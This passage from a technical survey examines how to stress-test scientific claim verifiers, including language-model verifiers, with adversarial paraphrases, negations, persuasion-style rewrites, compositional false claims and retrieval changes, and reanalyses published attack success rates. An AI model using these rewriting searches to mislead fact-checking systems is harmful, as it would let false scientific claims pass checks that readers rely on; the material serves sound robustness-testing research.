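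The stopping rule checks only whether the verdict has changed. A working verifier also changes its verdict when a claim's meaning changes, so the search can end on an invalid claim as easily as on a valid one. The only safeguard is self-reflection by the same language model that wrote the claim. Islam and colleagues expected some invented content for this reason, and they rejected 12 of 54 successful paraphrases in their own review.

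Each round can submit 2N new claims, so the search can use up to 2NR verdicts per original claim, or 400 with a population of 10 and 20 rounds. Islam and colleagues do not state the values of N and R they used for their main results. On a sample of 50 SciFact claims, they found that accuracy under attack fell as they increased the population, the number of rounds or the number of reflections. A larger search would therefore probably have raised their success rates.

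### What the search achieved

The next table shows how many correct verdicts each attack turned wrong, with the attack success rate in brackets. Islam and colleagues published only percentages, so the SciFact counts are derived from the 188 development claims labelled supported or refuted.

| Dataset and verifier | Correct at the start | PWWS | TextFooler | BAE | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
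| SciFact, MultiVerS | 170 of 188 | 65 (38%) | 60 (35%) | 15 (9%) | 115 (68%) |
| SciFact, retrieval-augmented | 149 of 188 | 91 (61%) | 86 (58%) | 19 (13%) | 115 (77%) |
| HealthVer, MultiVerS | 136 of 182 | 77 (57%) | 72 (53%) | 13 (10%) | 95 (70%) |
| HealthVer, retrieval-augmented | 131 of 182 | 87 (66%) | 83 (63%) | 22 (17%) | 103 (79%) |

The figure of 182 HealthVer claims is inferred from the reported percentages. Islam and colleagues list 1,096 test claims, but their results do not fit that number. They report 15.38% accuracy under attack for the retrieval-augmented verifier. With 1,096 claims, 168 correct verdicts would give 15.33% and 169 would give 15.42%. With 182 claims, 28 correct verdicts give 15.38%, and almost all the other HealthVer percentages also match whole numbers out of 182. The experiment therefore probably used a sample about a sixth the size of the listed test set,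 which makes the HealthVer results less precise than they appear.

The genetic algorithm changed the same number of verdicts for both verifiers on SciFact, as described in the first section. On HealthVer, the counts differed by only eight.

Islam and colleagues report average gains over the older attacks of about 35 percentage points on MultiVerS and 32 on the retrieval-augmented verifier. These averages include BAE, which did badly throughout. Compared with PWWS, the strongest of the three older attacks, the gain was 29 points for MultiVerS on SciFact and 12 to 16 points in the other three rows.

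These counts don't exclude altered claims whose meaning changed, which makes one result on SciFact hard to interpret. PWWS changed 91 correct verdicts of the retrieval-augmented verifier but only 65 of MultiVerS, although language-model verifiers are supposed to handle swapped words better. The retrieval-augmented verifier may have been more vulnerable to the attack, but it may also have been better at detecting when a swap had changed the claim's meaning, in which case some of the 91 new verdicts were correct.

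Islam and colleagues did not run T5-ParEvo for comparison, arguing that it had already scored below the word-substitution attacks, which their own method beat. But T5-ParEvo scored lower partly because its filter had removed invalid claims. It is still unclear which of the two methods finds more valid attacks.

### How much comes from logic and how much from rewording

Islam and colleagues also ran their search on MultiVerS with each alteration alone, and again with each one left out. The table gives the attack success rates.

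| Alteration | SciFact, alone | SciFact, left out | HealthVer, alone | HealthVer, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 41.17% | 38.82% | 46.32% | 46.33% |
| Negation | 14.11% | 58.23% | 10.29% | 64.71% |
| General-to-specific | 3.52% | 67.06% | 19.11% | 60.29% |
| Generalization | 8.23% | 62.94% | 11.03% | 62.50% |
| Vague wording | 2.35% | 62.94% | 8.08% | 65.44% |
| Union | 7.64% | 54.12% | 22.79% | 58.09% |
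| All six together | 67.65% | | 69.85% | |

Rewording caused most of the errors. On SciFact, paraphrase alone turned about 70 correct verdicts wrong, the other five alterations together turned 66, and all six turned 115. The other five therefore added about 45 wrong verdicts to those from paraphrase. Not all of these 45 are due to logic, because many negations only reword the claim.

The table understates the success rates of two logical alterations. Generalization and union apply only to refuted claims, but the percentages divide by all 170 claims that MultiVerS judged correctly. SciFact's development set has 64 refuted claims, and MultiVerS made 18 errors overall, so it judged between 46 and 64 of the refuted claims correctly. Union's 13 successes are therefore 20% to 28% of the claims it could have been used on, and generalization's 14 are 22% to 30%. General-to-specific and vague wording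 could be used on at least 106 supported claims but succeeded on only 6 and 4 of them, respectively.

Some of the 14 generalization successes may be correct verdicts, because the alteration works only if a claim about a category covers every member. Union's stronger result on HealthVer may be partly due to that dataset's looser labels for compound claims, which could train a verifier to support a union when the evidence supports only the added half.

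Paraphrase is also less impressive compared with the older attacks. It changed 70 MultiVerS verdicts on SciFact, compared with 65 for PWWS, and 63 on HealthVer, compared with 77 for PWWS. Raw success rates don't measure whether an attack preserves meaning, which is the main reason to prefer a paraphrase to a word swap. Islam and colleagues ran this breakdown only on MultiVerS, so the results could differ for a verifier built on a large language model.

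### One claim over 72 steps

The genetic algorithm can also alter a claim it has already altered. Islam and colleagues show four stages of a 72-step chain that began with the supported claim "Activation of PPM1D suppresses p53 function". PPM1D is an enzyme, and p53 is a protein that helps prevent cancer.

| Step | Alteration | Altered claim | Does the original verdict carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
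| 1 | Paraphrase | p53 function is suppressed when PPM1D is activated | Yes |
| 11 | Union | adds that this effect counteracts cell death through BCL-2 | No |
| 22 | General-to-specific | limits the effect to melanoma cells | Only if the original covers every cell type |
| 72 | Vague wording | "Activation of PPM1D affects p53 activity" | Yes |

The union at step 11 breaks the method's conditions, because Islam and colleagues allow unions only for refuted claims and this claim was supported. They also write that if a verifier refutes the union of two supported claims, the attack has failed, probably because the language model linked the claims improperly. That happened here, since the union, discussed in the previous section, turns two separate effects into cause and effect.

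At step 22 the claim no longer includes the link to BCL-2, but it is now about melanoma. Evidence from another kind of cell would support the original without showing whether this version is true. The claim also now refers to TP53, the gene, instead of p53, the protein it encodes. A reader could take "repression of TP53" to mean that the cell makes less of the protein, which is a different mechanism from suppressing the protein's function.

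The final claim still follows from the original, even though at least one step between them was invalid. If PPM1D suppresses p53, then it affects p53, so evidence that supports the original claim also supports the final one. MultiVerS labeled the original claim as supported and the final claim as refuted. If it used the same evidence for both, these verdicts are inconsistent. A tester should therefore compare the final claim directly with the original.

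This chain recovered because later steps happened to remove what earlier ones had added. Without such repairs, if each step independently had a 98% chance of preserving the correct verdict, only about 23% of 72-step chains would end with a valid claim.

Replacing "suppresses" with "affects" in the original claim would have produced nearly the same final claim in one step. The search took 72 steps because it chose alterations at random and had no information about which weaker wording MultiVerS would misclassify.

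### Newer models and later attacks

MultiVerS and Llama 3.1 are now old systems. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, on scientific claims. The models judged each claim twice, once against a table or figure from a paper and once against an edited version that refuted the claim. A model scored only if it judged both correctly.

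The rewrites imitated ordinary editing, such as correcting grammar, improving fluency or adopting a more cautious tone. In two other conditions, the rewriting model inserted a single word. Only five of the 77 combinations of model and rewriting style changed the score significantly, and one of those improved it. The largest significant drop was for InternVL3-8B, whose score fell from 0.208 to 0.135 with the cautious rewrite.

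Accuracy can stay stable even when verdicts are inconsistent, because a verdict that becomes wrong can cancel out another that becomes right. Wu and colleagues found that the share of verdicts that changed was mostly below 15%, but that could still include many contradictions.

Wu and colleagues also collected ten verdicts per claim from each model and recorded how often the verdict was "supported". With cautious rewrites, this share rose for refuted claims in all 11 models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Part of the rise may be justified, because "roughly 30%" is a weaker claim than "30%" and easier to support. But the shift remained after they removed rewrites that put words like "roughly" before numbers or comparisons. The shift rarely changed a model's overall verdict because most models gave the same verdict nearly every time.

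These results are much milder than those of Islam and colleagues, but the tests were different. Wu and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and used one rewrite per claim in each style, without choosing it for its effect. A search tries many rewrites and keeps one that works, so these results don't show whether the models would withstand rewrites optimized against them.

Two other papers from 2026 give reasons to keep testing negated and reframed claims. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated prompts that models had answered correctly. The models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases and often repeated an answer that the negation had ruled out. The prompts were not scientific claims, but a verifier with the same weakness could treat "does not decrease" as "decreases" and return the opposite of the correct verdict. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026)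 found that framing a patient's medical question positively or negatively could change the direction of the answer, even when the model received the same expert-selected documents.

Optimized attacks on newer systems have mostly used claims on general topics. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025) used one language model to rewrite claims and another to study the failures and revise the instructions. The attack needed only true-or-false verdicts and 10 queries per claim. Its average success rate was 46.92% against two academic systems and two public services, compared with at most 26.56% for earlier attacks. Results might differ for scientific claims, because having to keep technical terms limits how a claim can be rewritten.

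### Choosing an attack for a test

A tester must first choose between a search and fixed templates, which apply the same planned change to every claim. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses paired templates for numbers in general claims, one that preserves the value and one that changes it. These pairs can expose a verifier that looks consistent because it ignores the number.

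Language models can also generate altered claims using a fixed set of techniques. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) began with 23 persuasion techniques and dropped eight that too often failed to preserve the claim's label. It then compared an attacker who picks one of the remaining 15 at random with one who always finds the most damaging. The first shows how the verifier handles a typical rewrite, and the second shows the worst result within the set.

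Templates also make comparisons fair, because every verifier receives the same altered claims. A search produces different claims for each verifier, so a difference in success rates may partly reflect how well the search went. But a search finds failures nobody thought to put in a template. A tester can use both by running a search on one verifier, checking the successful claims by hand, and adding the valid ones to a fixed set for testing later versions and other systems.

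If the tester does use a search, the meaning check should run during the search. When Ou and colleagues removed this check from their search, the share of changed verdicts rose slightly, from 42.1% to 43.3%, but the share that counted as valid attacks fell from 36.6% to 23.1%, because more of the altered claims failed the final check.

The tester next chooses whether to make one alteration or a chain of several. A single alteration shows what caused a failure. If replacing a verb with the weaker "affects" is the only change to the claim and the verdict changes, the verifier has trouble with the weaker verb. A chain may produce failures that no single change would, but their causes are harder to identify. When a chain succeeds, the tester can undo one change at a time, resubmit the claim, and keep only the changes needed for the failure.

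Every step in a chain must also preserve the same verdict. A supported claim stays supported when it is weakened repeatedly, but weakening a refuted claim even once may make it true. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AtomEval* that one attack, which removed or weakened details in refuted Wikipedia claims, had a raw success rate of 78.40%, but just 0.27% when they counted only the rewrites that preserved the false claim.

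The last choice is how many queries to allow. Published methods differ widely in what they need from the verifier and how long they run.

| Method | What it needs from the verifier | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| T5-ParEvo | verdicts | 50 rounds for the whole set of claims |
| Genetic algorithm of Islam and colleagues | verdicts and confidence scores | not stated |
| Ou and colleagues | verdicts and written explanations from a substitute system | 10 rounds per claim |
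| Bethany and Chiang | true-or-false verdicts | 10 queries per claim |

Ou and colleagues found that extra rounds continued to help, but with diminishing gains. For a verifier that searches the web and makes several language-model calls per claim, 400 queries for each of 170 claims would mean 68,000 full checks. A limit of 10 queries per claim would reduce that to 1,700. The tester should set the limit before the test and use the same one for every verifier. If the tester records the query at which each verdict first changes, others can calculate the success rate for any smaller limit without rerunning the attack. The tester should also resubmit some original claims unchanged, because a language model may give a different verdict on a second try.

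## Testing compound claims against their parts

The attacks in the previous section test for verdicts that change when they should stay the same. A verifier can also err by supporting a compound claim when the evidence contradicts one of its conditions. If the verifier refutes that condition when a tester submits it alone, the two verdicts are inconsistent, because a conjunction is true only if all its parts are true.

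In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) used clinical trials, tables and charts to write false claims designed to cause this error. All eight commercial language models they tested accepted these claims more often than ordinary false ones.

### Two rules and a shortcut

Liu and colleagues treat a claim as a list of conditions and use only two verdicts, accept and reject. They compare three ways of judging the claim from an evidence set:

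closed-world rule: accept the claim if the evidence supports every condition, and otherwise reject it

open-world rule: reject the claim if the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise accept it

prominent-condition shortcut: accept the claim if one piece of evidence supports its most prominent condition, and otherwise reject it

The most prominent condition is the one the evidence addresses most directly, so a reader can check it without combining passages. It is usually the claim's main statement about its subject.

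The closed-world and open-world rules give different results only when evidence is missing. For a verifier with three verdicts, "not enough information" counts as a rejection under the closed-world rule and as an acceptance under the open-world rule. Liu and colleagues treat the closed-world rule as the standard for science, where a claim needs positive support.

| What the evidence shows | Closed-world rule | Open-world rule | Shortcut |
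|---|---|---|---|
| It supports every condition | accept | accept | accept |
| It contradicts the prominent condition | reject | reject | reject |
| It supports the prominent condition but does not settle another | reject | accept | accept |
| It supports the prominent condition but contradicts another | reject | reject | accept |

Ordinary benchmarks mostly contain claims like those in the top two rows. Their creators usually make a claim false by changing its most noticeable element, such as a number, the direction of a trend or a label. A model that checks only this element judges such claims correctly, so a high score does not show whether it also checks the rest of the claim.

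Both rules reject claims like those in the bottom row, so these claims expose the shortcut but cannot show which rule a successful model follows. Liu and colleagues nevertheless count success as evidence for the closed-world rule. Distinguishing between the rules also requires claims with a condition that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts.

### False claims built from true observations

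The test claims come from three benchmarks. NLI4CT covers breast cancer trials, SCITAB covers tables in computer science papers, and SciVer covers charts from such papers. For each true claim, GPT-5-mini built a graph with three layers. The first layer has five observations, which state facts directly from the source. The second has three context statements, each combining at least two observations, and the third has three interpretations, each combining at least two context statements.

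GPT-5-mini then changed one context statement or interpretation and wrote a false claim based on the changed version. The observations stayed the same, so the claim's most prominent condition was still true. These false claims are compositional because finding the fault is meant to require combining several facts.

Not all of the published examples fit that design. In one, a breast cancer trial admits only Japanese women, and the false claim says that ethnic background does not matter. A single sentence in the eligibility criteria refutes this claim, although the instructions to GPT-5-mini ruled out claims that could be refuted that way. The example is a useful test of whether a model checks a less prominent condition, but it does not require combining facts.

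The SCITAB example has a different problem. Its table compares image-analysis methods in three settings. A method called TVmax has the best overall score in two of them and no result in the third. The changed interpretation is that TVmax consistently achieves the highest accuracy in all settings. This goes beyond the evidence, but the table arguably does not contradict it, so it would be acceptable under the open-world rule.

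One author validated all the claims and kept 203 of 242 for NLI4CT, 200 of 230 for SCITAB and 180 of 213 for SciVer. Most of the removed claims were ambiguous, and a few were accidentally true. The validator could see the graph and the intended fault, which makes it easier to agree that a claim is false. A stricter check would give a second person only the source and the claim. The benchmark *SciReview* instead uses expert-written passages and excludes errors that a reader could find by simple lookup.

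### Results for eight models

The table shows the percentage of ordinary false claims each model rejected, then the percentage of compositional false claims. The drop in percentage points is in brackets and may be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | NLI4CT | SCITAB | SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 (5.4) | 93.0 → 91.0 (2.0) | 92.5 → 87.7 (4.8) |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 (6.4) | 92.0 → 82.5 (9.5) | 84.5 → 73.4 (11.2) |
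| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 (14.2) | 88.0 → 77.0 (11.0) | 87.8 → 63.4 (24.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 (11.7) | 81.0 → 67.0 (14.0) | 59.2 → 50.7 (8.4) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 (12.7) | 89.0 → 74.0 (15.0) | 87.3 → 60.6 (26.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 (9.3) | 91.5 → 83.5 (8.0) | 90.6 → 76.1 (14.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 (5.4) | 92.5 → 89.5 (3.0) | 94.8 → 83.1 (11.7) |
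| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 (6.4) | 90.5 → 87.5 (3.0) | 91.1 → 85.9 (5.1) |

All 24 differences are in the same direction, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller ones are individually uncertain. Liu and colleagues give a sampling uncertainty of ±3 points, and three of the SCITAB drops are no larger than that. A 95% interval for the difference between two groups of about 200 claims would be wider, roughly ±5 to ±9 points. None of GPT-5.4's three drops clearly exceeds that margin.

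The SciVer results may also include claims that failed validation. Six of the eight percentages for compositional false claims match whole numbers out of the 213 claims generated, while only two match whole numbers out of the 180 that the validator kept. If the 33 rejected claims were included, a model that accepted one of them was not necessarily wrong. Even if Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted all 33, its drop on the valid claims would still be about 16 points, but GPT-5.4's drop could disappear.

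A model can also show a small drop because it rejects too many claims. On SciVer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 52.6% of true claims and GPT-5.4 accepted 55.9%, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Testers should therefore report how often a model accepts true claims as well as how often it rejects false ones.

Neither claim length nor model size fully explains the results. When Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each benchmark in a longer, more formal style, accuracy barely changed. In the open-weight Qwen3 family, larger models did better, but even the 32-billion-parameter version rejected only 73.4% of the compositional false claims on NLI4CT, compared with 93.6% of the ordinary ones. Newer generations have since replaced the eight commercial models tested, so the size of the drop needs measuring again.

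### Supplying facts or inferences

A model may accept a compositional false claim because it misses the relevant facts or because it fails to combine them. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues gave the eight models the source and progressively more of the graph. Adding the isolated observations made little difference on NLI4CT, helped slightly on SCITAB and lowered accuracy on SciVer. Adding the context statements then raised accuracy on all three benchmarks. Adding the interpretations brought accuracy close to its maximum on NLI4CT and SCITAB, but only back to its starting level on SciVer.

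Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have the facts but cannot make the inference themselves. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the full graph contains the original version of the statement that GPT-5-mini changed. In the breast cancer example, the original statement limits eligibility to Japanese women with invasive breast cancer. A model that receives it only has to recognize that the claim contradicts it.

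Models' inability to combine facts they know may not be permanent. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models combine facts, controlling for whether they know each one, and attributes a substantial share of the failures to limits on computation while the model generates its answer.

A tester can add a similar control by submitting each condition alone. This separates verifiers that contradict themselves from those that are consistently wrong, supporting both the compound claim and its false condition. Liu and colleagues did not collect verdicts on the separate conditions, so their results combine the two failures.

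### Stricter instructions

The second follow-up experiment tested whether a model only needs to be told which rule to apply. Gemini 3.0 Flash received either the open-world or the closed-world rule, with or without an instruction to split the claim into sub-claims first. The open-world instructions made it accept more claims, both true and false, and the closed-world instructions made it accept fewer. Splitting strengthened both effects.

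Under the strictest instructions, Gemini rejected more compositional false claims, but also more true ones. It still rejected fewer compositional false claims than it had ordinary false claims. Training Qwen3-8B on compositional examples similarly increased rejections without improving its reasoning.

When told to be strict, Gemini accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without special instructions. Liu and colleagues infer that model families differ in strictness but have the same underlying reasoning ability. In their results, however, GPT-5.4 accepted more true claims than Sonnet 4.5 and rejected more compositional false claims on all three benchmarks. Greater strictness alone would make a model reject more false claims but accept fewer true ones. The gaps range from 0.5 to 4.6 points, so this is only weak evidence of a difference in ability.

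Liu and colleagues also used a language model to score the written reasoning on NLI4CT, from 0 for checking one prominent condition to 100 for checking them all. For compositional false claims, Gemini's reasoning averaged 91.4 when it correctly rejected the claim and 65.1 when it wrongly accepted it. This fits the shortcut of checking only the prominent condition, but the scoring is partly circular because one of its four criteria lowers the score when a model notes gaps and accepts the claim anyway.

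### When decomposition helps

Decomposition is a possible remedy because it forces a verifier to look at every part of a claim. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) tested it on general claims and chatbot answers, where it tended to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, a method called FactScore split each claim into about four parts. This raised the score of the weaker of two entailment models, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of the stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. Each score averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score 50%.

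They explain the pattern with a simple model:

accuracy without decomposition = A(whole) × (1 − e)

accuracy with decomposition = A(parts) × (1 − E)

Here A is the verifier's accuracy on the whole claim or on its simpler parts, e is the error from a single search, and E is the combined error from splitting the claim and searching for each part. If e is 5%, splitting helps a weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 70% on whole claims to 85% on parts, provided E is below about 22%. It helps a strong verifier whose accuracy rises from 85% to 90% only if E is below about 10%. Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E, so the model explains the direction of the results but does not predict their size.

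They also combined one to nine sentences from chatbot answers into each text and had GPT-4o split it into a set number of sub-claims. The best results never used more sub-claims than the text had sentences. A fixed number of parts is therefore a poor choice for a mixed set of claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise notes that fixed splitting methods may work poorly when claims contain different numbers of facts.

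Other tests give little reason to expect splitting claims to help in general. In *MiniCheck* (2024), accepting a claim only if every part had support left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into sub-questions made a verifier less accurate because some sub-questions led its reasoning to side issues. Splitting too little also causes errors. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes multipart statements that the system left whole and then accepted on partial evidence, much as the shortcut would.

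The benefit also depends on which evidence accompanies each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each. Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours known to be true or false.

| What Qwen3-14B received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The rumour and all its evidence | 56.4 |
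| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |
| Sub-claims with Qwen's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 59.6 |
| Sub-claims with Qwen's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 43.4 |

Only the score of 62.7 was a clear improvement, and it required both human-selected evidence and correct verdicts on the parts. The setup in the last row is closest to that of an ordinary verifier, which has to produce its own verdicts and often has only the evidence for the whole claim. Using sub-claims without verdicts or matched evidence made no clear difference on COVID-19 claims, but it lowered F1 from 75.5 to 68.8 on a broader set of claims.

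### What decomposition leaves out

Hu and colleagues examined claims that a verifier judged correctly as a whole but wrongly once they were split into sub-claims. Some splits omitted the central statement. For example, one claim was that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. The split dropped the assertion that the regulator was wrong, leaving the sub-claims that other countries had "proved something", that the regulator withdrew approval, and that hydroxychloroquine was considered a COVID-19 drug.

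Other splits left out context needed to understand a sub-claim. A sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium produced the sub-claim "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which does not identify the bacterium. Some splits divided simple facts into redundant pieces, and a few changed the meaning. One of these negated a false claim, which made its sub-claims true.

The link between two facts is especially easy to lose when a claim is split. For example, "the drug lowered inflammation and thereby prevented heart attacks" might become "the drug lowered inflammation" and "patients had fewer heart attacks." A study could support both and still show that the drug prevented heart attacks in some other way.

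The frequency of such errors varies. In *VetScore* (2026), a manual check of 120 decompositions of veterinary text found problems in 11, most of them minor. Correcting these changed the average score across the 120 by only 0.006. Having a model review its own decompositions can help. In tests by Hu and colleagues with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this raised FactScore's result on one set of chatbot answers from 57.9% to 67.0%.

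*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees a decomposition preserves truth. A tester can check the decomposition of an individual claim by applying the definition of equivalence from the consistency rules. The split has lost content if all the sub-claims could be true while the original is false, and it has added content if the original could be true while a sub-claim is false.

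### Misleading texts made of true statements

Checking facts one by one fails completely when only their order is wrong. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini list the events in each, then write new versions with the events in a different order. Each event was still described correctly, but a consequence could now appear to be a cause.

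Zheng and colleagues measured how often an evaluation method scored an accurate summary above a misleading one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. FactScore, which checks each fact separately, reached 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2% when it judged the whole text. Their own method, DoveScore, which is designed to check both the facts and the order of events, reached 65.3%.

The small gain may be partly due to how DoveScore measures order. It counts the share of event pairs in the wrong order, so swapping two neighbouring events out of ten affects one pair in 45. The order score falls only from 1 to 0.98, even if those two events are the supposed cause and effect. The texts are stories, so the percentages may not carry over to research papers, but a similar error could occur in a claim that patients recovered after receiving a drug when they had recovered before it.

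A text can also mislead without stating anything false about order or cause. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) distinguishes between whether each fragment is true, what the fragments jointly support, and what a reader accepts. *Lying with Truths* (2026) argues that safeguards against such texts have to consider the evidence's source, its order and the causes it suggests. In a consistency test, if the claim says that one event "led to" another, that link is a condition the verifier should check. If readers merely infer the link, a verifier that supports the claim may mislead them, but it does not break a consistency rule.

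### Combining the verdicts

Even when a claim is split perfectly, errors accumulate as the verifier combines its verdicts. Suppose it judges each sub-claim correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. Under the closed-world rule, it would accept a true claim with five parts only 77% of the time, because a single mistake leads to rejection. It would accept a five-part claim with one false part about 4% of the time. Decomposition under this rule therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, as the strict instructions did for Gemini.

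Akhter and colleagues also tried a smaller model that judged sub-claims less accurately than Qwen but answered "unverified" more than twice as often. With matched evidence, using its verdicts gave an F1 of 58.4 for whole rumours, close to the 59.6 with Qwen's. They conclude that withholding a verdict does less harm than giving a wrong one, although the smaller model's results varied widely between runs.

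Some systems avoid the closed-world rule because it is sensitive to single errors. Hu and colleagues gave each sub-claim a support score from 0 to 1, took the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low scores, and accepted the claim if the result was above 0.5. If all but one of a claim's n parts score 1, the claim passes whenever the remaining part scores above 1/(n + 1). That threshold is 0.33 for two parts, 0.2 for four and 0.1 for nine, so adding true parts makes it easier for a claim with one false part to pass.

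The breast cancer trial shows the effect of each combining method. The false claim is that women with HER2-positive invasive breast cancer (a type with high levels of the protein HER2) are eligible if their tumour is larger than 2 cm, whatever their geographic or ethnic background. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Sub-claim | Eligibility criterion | Correct verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
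| The trial is for women with invasive breast cancer | invasive breast cancer, women only | supported | 0.95 |
| The cancer must be HER2-positive | confirmed high HER2 | supported | 0.95 |
| The tumour must be larger than 2 cm | larger than 2 cm | supported | 0.95 |
| Women of any background are eligible | Japanese women only | refuted | 0.25 |

The correct combined verdict is "refuted". A verifier would support the claim if it checked only the disease and tumour size, or if it used the harmonic mean, which is 0.56 for these scores. Even the closed-world rule gives "supported" if the split leaves out the last sub-claim.

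Changing "women of any background" to "Japanese women" makes all four sub-claims true, but the whole claim can still be false. The trial also excludes women already treated for breast cancer, so some Japanese women who meet the listed conditions are not eligible. Splitting the claim left out its statement that these conditions are sufficient. To judge the revised claim correctly, the verifier needs a fifth sub-claim stating that the trial has no other eligibility criteria. The evidence refutes this sub-claim.

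## Testing whether related claims are judged on different evidence

The consistency rules apply to verdicts on the same evidence set, but a verifier that uses the claim as its search query may retrieve different passages for different wordings of the same claim. If two equivalent claims receive contradictory verdicts, the verifier may have misjudged the evidence, or it may have judged each claim correctly against different passages.

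A change of wording can therefore also harm a system's performance through its search step. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote general-knowledge questions to be less formal, more polite, harder to read or ungrammatical. On one dataset, the rewrites lowered the performance of systems with a search step by 22.53% on average, compared with 10.78% for language models answering from memory.

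### How wording changes the search

Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, tested two language models on 100 SciFact claims using PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The simplest setup searched for the words of the claim, minus common ones such as "the". PubMed looks for papers that match every term in a query, so a misspelling or an unusual word can leave no results, in which case the program accepted papers that matched any of the words. The top five results included one of SciFact's evidence papers for only 4 of the 64 claims that had evidence (6%). When the models wrote their own short queries, the share rose to about 20%.

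When the models' own queries missed those papers, the verdict was still right for 75% of the claims with evidence, either because other papers worked just as well or because the models already knew the answer. Overall accuracy was 62%, compared with 79% and 86% when the two models received SciFact's abstracts directly. Some verdicts counted as errors may be correct based on newer papers, since SciFact's labels cover only particular abstracts.

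Full sentences can make poor queries in other sciences too. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* reports that searching Semantic Scholar with the whole claim found no paper for 83 of 85 claims about the half-lives of excited atomic nuclei. The researchers instead searched for the name of the nucleus followed by "isomer half-life". *SciClaims* (2025), which describes a system for biomedical claims, also notes that compact, less specific claims are more likely to retrieve related documents.

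Judging related claims on different evidence can produce contradictions between a general claim and a narrower one that entails it. If the evidence refutes the general claim, it must also refute the narrower one. But the narrower claim usually has more words, and a search for it may find nothing, so the verifier returns "refuted" for the general claim and "not enough information" for the narrower one. These verdicts look inconsistent even though the verifier never judged the narrower claim on the evidence that refutes it.

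Searching by meaning instead of shared words reduces this problem but does not remove it. Cao and colleagues tested two search models that compare numerical vectors. Rewording the questions reduced the share with an answer in the top five retrieved passages by about 15% on average. The largest drop, 40.41%, came from making search-engine questions less formal. Reordering the results with a second model improved performance overall but left the systems similarly sensitive to wording.

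Rare synonyms are a particular risk in biomedicine. *ModernBERT + ColBERT* (2025) gives the example of a query about "stroke" when the relevant papers use "cerebrovascular accident", which a keyword search treats as an unrelated term. One attack in the survey by Liu and colleagues replaces names with uncommon aliases for this reason. Many technical terms have established synonyms that change the query without changing the claim.

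### The cut-off and separate searches

A small change in ranking matters most near the cut-off, where dropping one place can remove a passage from the evidence set. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool that checks whether papers support the sentences citing them, had the right passage among its top ten candidates for 75% of sentences but among the top three for only 52%. For 23% of sentences, therefore, the right passage ranked fourth to tenth and would miss a cut-off of three. A more accurate ranking model raised the top-three figure to 69%.

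Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern in SciFact-Open. BM25 placed 31% of the relevant abstracts in the top three and 45% in the top ten. A neural re-ranker placed 48% in the top three and 71% in the top ten.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on how much research exists. Most SciFact-Open claims have at most one relevant abstract, and if the cut-off excludes it, a correct verdict changes to "not enough information". The claim that obesity is partly genetic has 24 relevant abstracts, so with a cut-off of three, two wordings of it could retrieve entirely different abstracts, all of them relevant. If studies on such a topic disagree, the two wordings could receive opposite verdicts.

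*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured how much the retrieved documents change when a question is paraphrased. It defines overlap as the number of documents that two searches share, divided by the number that appear in either. Across six general question-answering datasets, the average overlap between top-five lists ranged from 27% to 52%. Two lists of five overlap by 25% if they share two documents and by 43% if they share three.

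Searching again can make the evidence set worse. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier that reads at most eight passages and selects them afresh after each search, so a newly found passage can push out one that the verdict depends on.

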